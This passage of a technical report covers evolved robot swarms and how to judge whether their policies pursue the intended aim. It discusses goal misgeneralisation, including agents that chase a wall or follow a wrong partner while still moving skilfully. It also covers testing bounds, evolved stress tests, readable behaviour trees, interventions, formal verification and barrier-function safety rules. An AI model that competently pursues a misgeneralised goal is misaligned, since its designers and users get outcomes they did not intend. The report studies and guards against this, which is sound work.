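Now someone puts a wire-mesh partition across the middle of the corridor. The robots can still sense each other through it, and they start at 4 and 8 metres. With "avoid neighbours", they still end up 10 metres apart. With "find a free wall", they drive towards each other because the partition is now the nearest wall, and they stop at 5 and 7 metres, 2 metres apart.

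More runs in the original corridor would not reveal this difference. If $A$ and $B$ are the two policies, the odds that the robots are running $B$ after $n$ runs are

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{runs})}{P(A \mid \text{runs})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{run}_i \mid B)}{P(\text{run}_i \mid A)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times 1^n$$

Each run is equally likely under either policy, so no number of runs changes the odds of one against the other. Further testing helps only if it can produce a situation in which the policies act differently.

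This matters unless the tests cover the conditions of use. Someone whose corridor will never have a partition can use either policy. But swarm designers can rarely be sure that their tests cover everything, because they cannot list every encounter in advance.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. In the corridor, the goals could be "get far apart" and "get each robot to a wall of its own". Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it may produce one that competently pursues the unintended goal elsewhere, with very poor results for the intended one. The proof concerns idealised agents and shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is.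 But evolutionary search has the same weakness here, because the two corridor policies always earn the same score and selection cannot favour either.

Including the partition in training may not help if it appears too rarely. Suppose that one run in 100 has the partition, with the robots starting at 4 and 8 metres, and that the score is their final distance as a share of 10 metres. "Find a free wall" scores 1.0 in each of the 99 runs without the partition and 0.2 in the run with it, for an average of 0.992. If the search tests each candidate ten times, there is about a 90% chance that a given candidate is never tested with the partition.

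Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of training cases that distinguish the two goals is no more than $\varepsilon$, training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

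One proposal is to choose training cases by regret, which is the best possible score minus the policy's score. In the open corridor, the regret of "find a free wall" is zero, but with the partition it is 0.8. An adversary that looks for high regret would keep choosing the partition until the policy changed. This works only if the simulator can produce the partition and the score is correct there. In experiments with simple simulated mazes, policies trained with existing regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than policies trained on random cases, but the problem remained.

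### Misgeneralisation in experiments

The robots that drive to the partition show misgeneralisation. They still navigate and stop as well as they did in training, but now pursue the wrong aim.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they call the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

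This behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the character went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. They also found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. A small amount of the right variety can therefore help a lot, although the proof about rare cases does not guarantee this.

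It is hard to predict which aim a policy will acquire. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape generally mattered more than colour. When they trained some agents on one target and then another, preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. If evolution works similarly, a group that evolves on an easy task and then a harder one could keep an aim from the easy task.

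The closest example to a group involves an agent and a partner. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert partner visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), when researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite receiving negative rewards. The agent still moved skilfully, but it had learned to follow its partner rather than find the correct order.

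Even after this test, it was unclear exactly what the agent had learned. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the study behind the example, reports that the agent could repeat the partner's wrong route after the partner had gone. The researchers could not tell whether it had memorised the route or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner leaves, while keeping their order. An agent that had memorised the route would then go to the old places, and one that had memorised the order would go to the new ones.

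None of these experiments used an evolved robot group, and researchers set up many of the known examples to demonstrate the problem. However, the Alignment Forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* lists the partner-following case among those that arose without any coaxing. The evidence shows that misgeneralisation can happen when training rewards only results, but not how often it happens in evolved swarms.

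### Wrong aim, wrong score or lack of skill?

Applying the original formula to the new behaviour is one way to tell misgeneralisation from misspecification. Langosco and colleagues point out that a misgeneralising policy scores poorly on the reward it was trained with, while a misspecified reward gives unwanted behaviour a high score. The robots on either side of the partition are only 2 metres apart, so the distance formula gives them a low score, and the fault is in what they learned. Blimps that park instead of searching get a high entropy score, so the fault is in the formula.

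This is harder when people's judgements supply the score, because people may not have judged the case in question. The *more examples of goal misgeneralization* post discusses a language model, trained on human ratings, that answers a question it should have declined. If the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, the model has misgeneralised; otherwise, the ratings were at fault. According to the post, questions about what raters would have preferred are likely to become harder to answer as systems become more complicated.

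Lack of skill is different from both. In the sphere task, according to *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent got stuck when its view of the world was turned upside down. Similarly, the camera-guided robots that rotated on the spot when their images were noisy weren't competently pursuing anything. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that teams fighting simulated battles won about 60% of them in conditions they had trained in but about 20% in unfamiliar ones. This drop doesn't show that the teams were pursuing another aim, since a team that had lost its skill would also win less often.

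The two problems need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improvements that usually help a policy in new conditions can be useless or harmful if its aim is wrong. Better navigation would help robots that get stuck on the way to the right place, but the wall-seeking robots would only reach the partition sooner.

### What each result supports

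An evolved group can score higher or lower than a designed one, and its behaviour can be similar or different. The robots discussed so far include an example of each combination.

| | Similar behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved group scores higher** | Blimps climbing a wall | Wheeled robots spreading out |
| **Evolved group scores lower** | Blimps spreading out | Eight foraging robots, compared with planned spirals |

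In the wall-climbing task, Rajbhandari and Sofge observed that the evolved blimps moved towards both their closest neighbours and the wall. Their designed policy does much the same, so the search probably found a better balance between the two movements. This is fairly good evidence that the evolved blimps do what the designed ones do, but more effectively. It also means that both policies depend on a fault in the height sensor.

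The blimps that had to spread out also seemed to follow the designed rule, but they scored slightly lower. The simplest explanation is that the search found the same idea and tuned it less well. A longer search might close the gap, and the lower score is no reason to suspect a different aim. But the evidence for the similarity is only what the researchers saw in one arena.

The wheeled robots scored higher by behaving differently, which could mean that evolution found a better solution or an exploit. Which it is depends on what earned the extra points and whether the designers want it. Much of the advantage here seems to come from the designed robots' tendency to gather at the edges, when the designers wanted an even spread. In this respect, the evolved policy looks like a better solution.

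The evolved policy might still have drawbacks that its higher score doesn't reflect, because the entropy formula leaves them out. Constant spinning could drain the battery or blur the picture from a camera used to look for survivors. A robot that reverses may also hit a wall behind it, because it can sense walls only in front.

Beating the designed policy can be weaker evidence of the intended behaviour than matching it. The comparison relies on the evolved policy resembling one that a person designed to produce that behaviour. If the evolved policy wins by a large margin, it must be doing something differently, and the designed policy provides no evidence that the difference is intended.

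An evolved policy that scores lower than the designed one and behaves differently is the hardest result to interpret. With eight foraging robots, the evolved networks collected about half as many seeds as the planned spirals. Collecting seeds was the purpose of the task, so the evolved policy was probably just worse. But if the scoring formula doesn't capture the task's purpose, the lower-scoring group may be the better one, as with blimps that sweep the arena instead of parking. A low-scoring policy that behaves unusually is therefore worth watching before it is discarded.

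### When is it useful to talk about an aim?

It may seem odd to ask about the aim of a small neural network. An EvoStick policy, for example, only turns the current sensor readings into wheel speeds. Saying that the robot is trying to get to the shelter may add nothing to a description of these responses.

Describing the robots as having an aim can even make predictions worse. Suppose that they gather in the white shelter because they stop on white ground. If someone paints a white patch outside the shelter, some robots will stop there, as the simpler description "the robots stop on white" predicts. Someone who assumed that they aim for the shelter would expect them to drive over the patch.

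This objection is right about many reactive policies, but misgeneralisation doesn't require a network to have desires or a picture of its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines a goal by how a system behaves, without assuming anything about its inner workings. In this sense, an aim is a result the system keeps bringing about in different circumstances. The word is useful if it helps predict what the system will do in untested circumstances.

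Brown and Young tested whether such predictions work. They put 108 of their trained agents in mazes with pairs of objects. There were 24 objects, which made 276 pairs. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single preference score, $s$, and modelled the chance of choosing object $i$ over object $j$ as

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Scores fitted on three-quarters of the pairs were used to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. About 90% of the predictions were correct, although nothing in the training required consistent choices between pairs of objects. So 24 numbers summarised most of what an agent would do in 276 situations, which is a good reason to say it preferred some objects to others.

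Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether a goal explains a path $\tau$ better than a fixed set of responses does. They calculate two averages:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing a goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if the system is following a fixed policy $d$, averaged over possible policies. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or policy is before seeing the path. If the first average is higher, it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal.

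Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid. One simulated policy reliably went to where its target had been in training, even after the target had moved. The test gave a probability of over 99.9% that this policy was pursuing a goal. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability was about 7%. The test therefore distinguished a wrong aim from a lack of skill. However, the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger problems, and the researchers acknowledge that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into it.

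Theoretical results about predicting agents may not apply to simple swarms either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's actions in a new environment. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work. A robot whose wheels respond only to a weighted sum of its current sensor readings does not clearly have one.

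A claim about a swarm's aim also has to make clear whether the aim belongs to the robot or the group. A blimp that moves away from its neighbours has no measure of how evenly the group is spread, so "spread out evenly" can only describe what the group does. Researchers could test that description by pushing the blimps into a corner halfway through a run, removing five of them or putting an obstacle in the way. If the group spread out again each time, it would be useful to say that it aims to spread out. If it stayed in the corner, "spreads out from the centre of this arena" would be a better description.

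## What further evidence would justify relying on an evolved policy?

A good average score doesn't show how often a policy fails, what makes it fail or why it usually works. Random tests, searches for failures, readable policies, interventions and formal proofs each help answer some of these questions, and a fixed safety rule can limit some of the harm from failures they miss. All of these methods also work for hand-designed policies.

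### How much do clean runs prove?

Suppose that a policy fails in a share $p$ of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

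For 60 runs, $p$ is about 4.9%. So even if none of the 60 blimp runs had gone wrong, the policy's true failure rate could still have been about 1 in 20. For large $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Time on real robots, at two minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 20 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

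Resetting the robots and charging their batteries would add to these times. Francesca and colleagues ran each policy ten times on real robots, which is enough to compare average scores but gives very little information about rare failures. Thousands of runs are practical in a simulator, but the limit then applies only to failures in the simulator.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those tested. Suppose one building in ten has a feature that the tests never included, and the policy might fail in every such building. After 60 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate across all buildings is then $0.9 \times 4.9\% + 10\% \approx 14.4\%$. More runs of the same kind can't bring this limit below 10%.

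A tester has to decide what counts as a failure before starting. If the designers change the policy after seeing a failure, they have to start counting test runs from zero again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

### Evolving the test instead of the policy

Random tests seldom produce the unusual combinations of circumstances that cause rare failures. *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Wei, Timmis and Alexander, 2017) uses a genetic algorithm to search for these combinations. It tests a hand-designed flocking policy, but the method uses only observations of the group's behaviour, so it would also work on an evolved policy. Wei (2018) developed the method further in a doctoral thesis with the same title.

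In the thesis, ten simulated robots follow a leader from one corner of an arena six metres square to a goal in the opposite corner. A robot that can't see the leader follows its neighbours. In an empty arena, the whole flock reaches the goal. Each test is a layout of obstacles, each described by five numbers that give its position, length, width and orientation. The genetic algorithm starts with 20 random layouts, runs the flock in each, and combines and mutates the layouts that disrupt the flock most. Every layout has to leave a clear path to the goal, because walling the flock in would otherwise be the easiest way to stop it.

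The flock's score is

$$\frac{1+\psi}{2} \times \frac{R}{10}$$

where $R$ is the number of robots still with the leader at the end, and $\psi$ is 1 if they all face the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out. If fewer than five robots remain, the score is zero, which Wei calls a total failure.

Wei ran five searches of 50 generations each, a total of 5,000 simulated runs, and compared the resulting 100 layouts with random ones. The flock averaged 0.215 on the evolved layouts and 0.654 on the random ones. This comparison favours the evolved layouts as tests, because Wei generated 5,000 random layouts but picked 100 of them at random instead of taking the 100 on which the flock scored lowest. If just 2% of the random layouts caused a total failure, the flock would average zero on those 100.

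A second comparison is fairer because it includes every random test. Wei sorted failures into 20 types by the angle and relative speed at which the flock last split. With 12,000 runs for each method, the evolved layouts produced 17 types and the random ones produced eight, all among the 17. In the earlier paper, Wei and colleagues found 17 types with evolved layouts and nine with random ones, using 8,000 runs for each. But most of the types differ only by ten degrees in the angle of the split, so the 17 types may have fewer than 17 causes.

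Wei traced the total failures mainly to robots losing the flock when obstacles slowed them down or turned them aside. Wei then made robots move and turn faster when they had fallen too far behind, which raised the average score on the old layouts from 0.215 to 0.398. On 100 new layouts evolved against the repaired policy, the average was 0.331. The standard deviation was 0.216 and no score lay between 0 and 0.3, so some of the new layouts must still have caused total failures. A policy that passes the tests used to repair it therefore still needs a new search for failures.

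This kind of testing takes thousands of simulated runs, and the tester has to choose which conditions the search varies. A search over obstacle layouts, for example, won't find a failure that requires a dirty camera lens. It also can't estimate how often failures will happen in use, because it picks layouts for their difficulty rather than for how common they are.

### Policies that people can read

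If people can read a policy, they can look for faults in it without waiting for a run to expose them. People can read the state machines that Vanilla and Chocolate build, and the behaviour trees that Neupane and Goodrich evolved.

A robot with a behaviour tree works through it from the top several times a second, and each branch returns "success", "failure" or "still running". A sequence node tries its branches in order and continues only while they succeed. A selector node tries its branches in order and moves on only when one fails. For example, a selector could have these three branches:

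1. a sequence of "is an obstacle close?" and "turn away";
2. a sequence of "is the target ahead?" and "drive towards it";
3. "wander".

If no obstacle is close, the first sequence fails and the selector goes on to the second. Earlier sequences take priority, so this robot would turn away from an obstacle even when the target is in view.

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) evolved behaviour trees for nine small robots that had to push a blue frisbee to the left. The robots ran the evolutionary search on their own computers, using simulations of the swarm. The researchers then analysed the main tree from the search that scored highest in simulation. A program reduced this tree from 134 nodes to nine by removing parts that could not affect the robot, such as branches that follow an always-failing branch in a sequence.

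The short version describes two behaviours. A robot that doesn't have the frisbee straight ahead drives in an anticlockwise circle and turns towards anything blue it sees. When the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot drives forward if it is facing left. If it is facing right, it stops driving forward, so it doesn't push the frisbee the wrong way. A reader can use this description to find likely faults, such as the robots chasing any other blue object, or pushing the frisbee the wrong way if their compass is wrong.

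Even so, the group's behaviour was hard to predict from the tree. When Jones and colleagues simulated a single robot, it often pushed the frisbee in a circle. Two robots side by side corrected each other's drift and pushed the frisbee steadily to the left. No branch of the tree describes this cooperation, which the researchers demonstrated in simulation. The group's score also rose faster than the number of robots, up to a group of seven.

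Jones and colleagues used what they had learned to adjust four numbers in the tree by hand, which raised a lone robot's score from 0.039 to 0.12 and the group's from 0.27 to 0.30. A person would struggle to make such a targeted change to the weights of a neural network. But they measured the improvement only in simulation, and readable policies don't remove the reality gap. Across their 20 searches, the average score was 0.205 in simulation but 0.085 for the real robots in the last two minutes, when the robots were running a mixture of related trees.

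### Changing something and predicting the result

Reading a policy or watching a group can suggest a rule that explains the group's behaviour. An intervention tests that rule by changing one thing whose effect the rule predicts. Interventions are most useful when another rule explains the ordinary runs equally well, as with the two corridor policies "avoid neighbours" and "find a free wall".

Suppose the corridor is again 12 metres long and a safety routine stops the robots one metre from any wall. The tester puts one robot at 5 metres and holds the other still at 8 metres. The table shows where each rule would send the first robot.

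| Change | "Avoid neighbours" | "Find a free wall" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left, to 1 metre | Left, to 1 metre |
| Move the other robot to 2 metres | Right, to 11 metres | Right, to 11 metres |
| Remove the other robot | Stays at 5 metres | Left, to 1 metre |
| Blank out the policy's wall readings | Left, to 1 metre | Stays at 5 metres |
| Put a wire-mesh board at 7 metres | Left, to 1 metre | Right, to 6 metres |

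The last three changes distinguish between the rules, but moving the other robot doesn't, because wherever that robot stands, the only free wall is on the opposite side.

A few such tests can provide more evidence about which rule a robot follows than thousands of ordinary runs. Suppose a robot does what its own rule predicts 90% of the time and what the other rule predicts 10% of the time. Each result that fits "avoid neighbours" then multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by nine. Three such results, if independent, multiply the odds by $9^3 = 729$, whereas further runs in the open corridor leave them unchanged.

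The robot may follow neither rule. If it spins on the spot when the other robot is gone, both predictions fail and the tester needs another explanation. Removing something can also create sensor readings that never occurred during evolution, and a neural network's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Testing several different changes is therefore safer than relying on one.

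Jones and colleagues ran this kind of test on their frisbee robots by varying where two of them started. They compared the evolved tree with a simple one that only drove forward and avoided collisions. If the evolved robots had been finding the frisbee by luck, they should have done about as badly as the simple tree when they started far away. In 100,000 simulated runs of each tree, the simple tree usually scored around zero, while the evolved tree's median score fell only gradually with distance. This is good evidence that the evolved robots seek the frisbee.

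Holding one robot still can expose a different weakness. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) mentions a robot that held the whole swarm in place because its wheels had stopped turning while the rest of it worked normally. Switching the robot off completely might not have revealed this problem, because the others might no longer have treated it as a member of the group.

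### What can a formal proof cover?

Tests sample situations, while a proof can cover all the situations in a mathematical model. The easiest proofs concern one decision by one robot. In an EvoStick network, each wheel's speed depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. If input $x_i$ can lie anywhere between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the largest possible sum is

$$b + \sum_i \max(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

where $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is the constant. Take a wheel that turns forwards only when the sum is positive, and suppose that it has two inputs: front proximity, with a weight of −4, and light, with a weight of 2. The constant is 1. With an obstacle close ahead, proximity is between 0.8 and 1, and light can be anything from 0 to 1. The largest sum is $1 - 4 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 1 = -0.2$, so the wheel never turns forwards, whatever the exact readings are.

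Networks with hidden layers are much harder to check, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes one-step checks as the most mature kind, but warns that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up over a long run.

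To prove something about a whole run, a model checker has to follow the robots and their surroundings through every state they can reach. The number of states grows quickly with the number of robots. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, one robot has 400 possible positions, three have $400^3 = 64$ million joint positions, and seven have about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that in one line of research, which used models very close to the robots' real control programs, checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

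Homogeneous groups can be modelled with far fewer states, because it often doesn't matter which robot is doing what. If each of 20 robots is in one of four modes, there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to assign the modes. A model that records only how many robots are in each mode has $\binom{23}{3} = 1{,}771$ states. But it doesn't record where the robots are, so it can't show whether two of them will collide.

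A proof for ten robots may not hold for nine or eleven. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a counting method that checks a smaller, abstract model to cover a swarm of any size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried it on the alpha algorithm, a hand-written rule for keeping wandering robots together. The RoboStar project's checks of the same algorithm model only a single robot, so they can show that the robot follows its rule but not that the group stays together.

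#### A worked case with drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies model checking to groups of three, five and seven simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and have to reach three targets. Their policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, but the checking method doesn't depend on that kind of training, so researchers could try it on evolved networks too.

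The networks were too complicated to check directly. Farooq and Iqbal therefore trained a decision tree to imitate each one, and with five drones the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given kind of state. PRISM examined the drones in pairs, using statistics from simulated runs to represent the others. Adding up the pairs' collision probabilities gives an upper limit for the group:

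$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

For five drones, this was 0.3%, below the chosen limit of 1%. The policy met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and almost four hours for seven.

The calculation concerns the trees, however, and the drones would fly with the networks. If a tree and its network disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions in a run of $H$ steps, Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case limit for the network is

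$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

This limit excludes nothing, as they acknowledge, because no probability can exceed 1. They instead ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of episodes, so the conclusion about the networks rests on random testing.

The statistics used for the other drones are a further source of error. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the result for each pair could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points. With 21 pairs among seven drones, the errors could add up to 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, so the worst case doesn't support their claim that the total would still be well below it. Their simulations suggest that the real error is much smaller.

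Every proof about a group also depends on how well its model matches the world. The drones' model uses movement between squares instead of continuous flight, and it assumes that the drones start at random positions. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes the probabilities for its PRISM model from simulated runs, so any error in the simulator can carry over into the result. If a model lets robots slide along walls, a proof that they never get stuck could be correct for the model even though real robots might get stuck there.

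Marzari and colleagues still list verifying teams of agents as an open problem, including when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety. For now, a proof is most useful for a narrow claim about a small group or a single robot, such as "never drives forwards with an obstacle close ahead".

### Safety rules that override the policy

Designers can also add a fixed rule that checks each action while the robots are working and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. The rule can be much simpler than the policy, which makes its properties easier to prove.

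Control barrier functions are one way to write such a rule. The designer defines a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, and limits how fast it may fall. To keep a robot at least one metre from a wall at distance $d$, set $h = d - 1$ and allow an approach speed $v$ of at most

$$v \le 0.5\,h$$

At 3 metres from the wall, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre a second. At 1.5 metres, the limit is 0.25 metres a second, and at 1 metre it is zero. Since $h$ can shrink by at most half its current value per second, it satisfies $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-0.5t}$ and never becomes negative. This holds whatever speed the evolved policy commands, as long as the sensor is accurate and the robot can brake as quickly as the rule requires.

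For more complicated systems, researchers sometimes learn the barrier function from data. Marzari and colleagues point out that researchers then have to verify the learned function as well, so they still face part of the original problem.

A safety rule can also change how the group behaves. Jones and colleagues placed a fixed collision-avoidance routine above their evolved tree, so a robot that sensed an obstacle turned away before doing anything else. This helped keep the two pushing robots apart, so it became part of how they worked together. Kraus and Kuckling's safety routine lowered scores in some tasks. Designers should therefore test the policy and the rule together. If the rule was switched on during evolution, removing it later could be dangerous, because evolution would not have eliminated policies that drive robots straight at walls and depend on the rule to stop them.

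Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot that halts whenever a person comes close might block a fire exit. A rule against collisions also can't prevent the harm that comes from not doing the job, because blimps that park instead of searching would still meet it.
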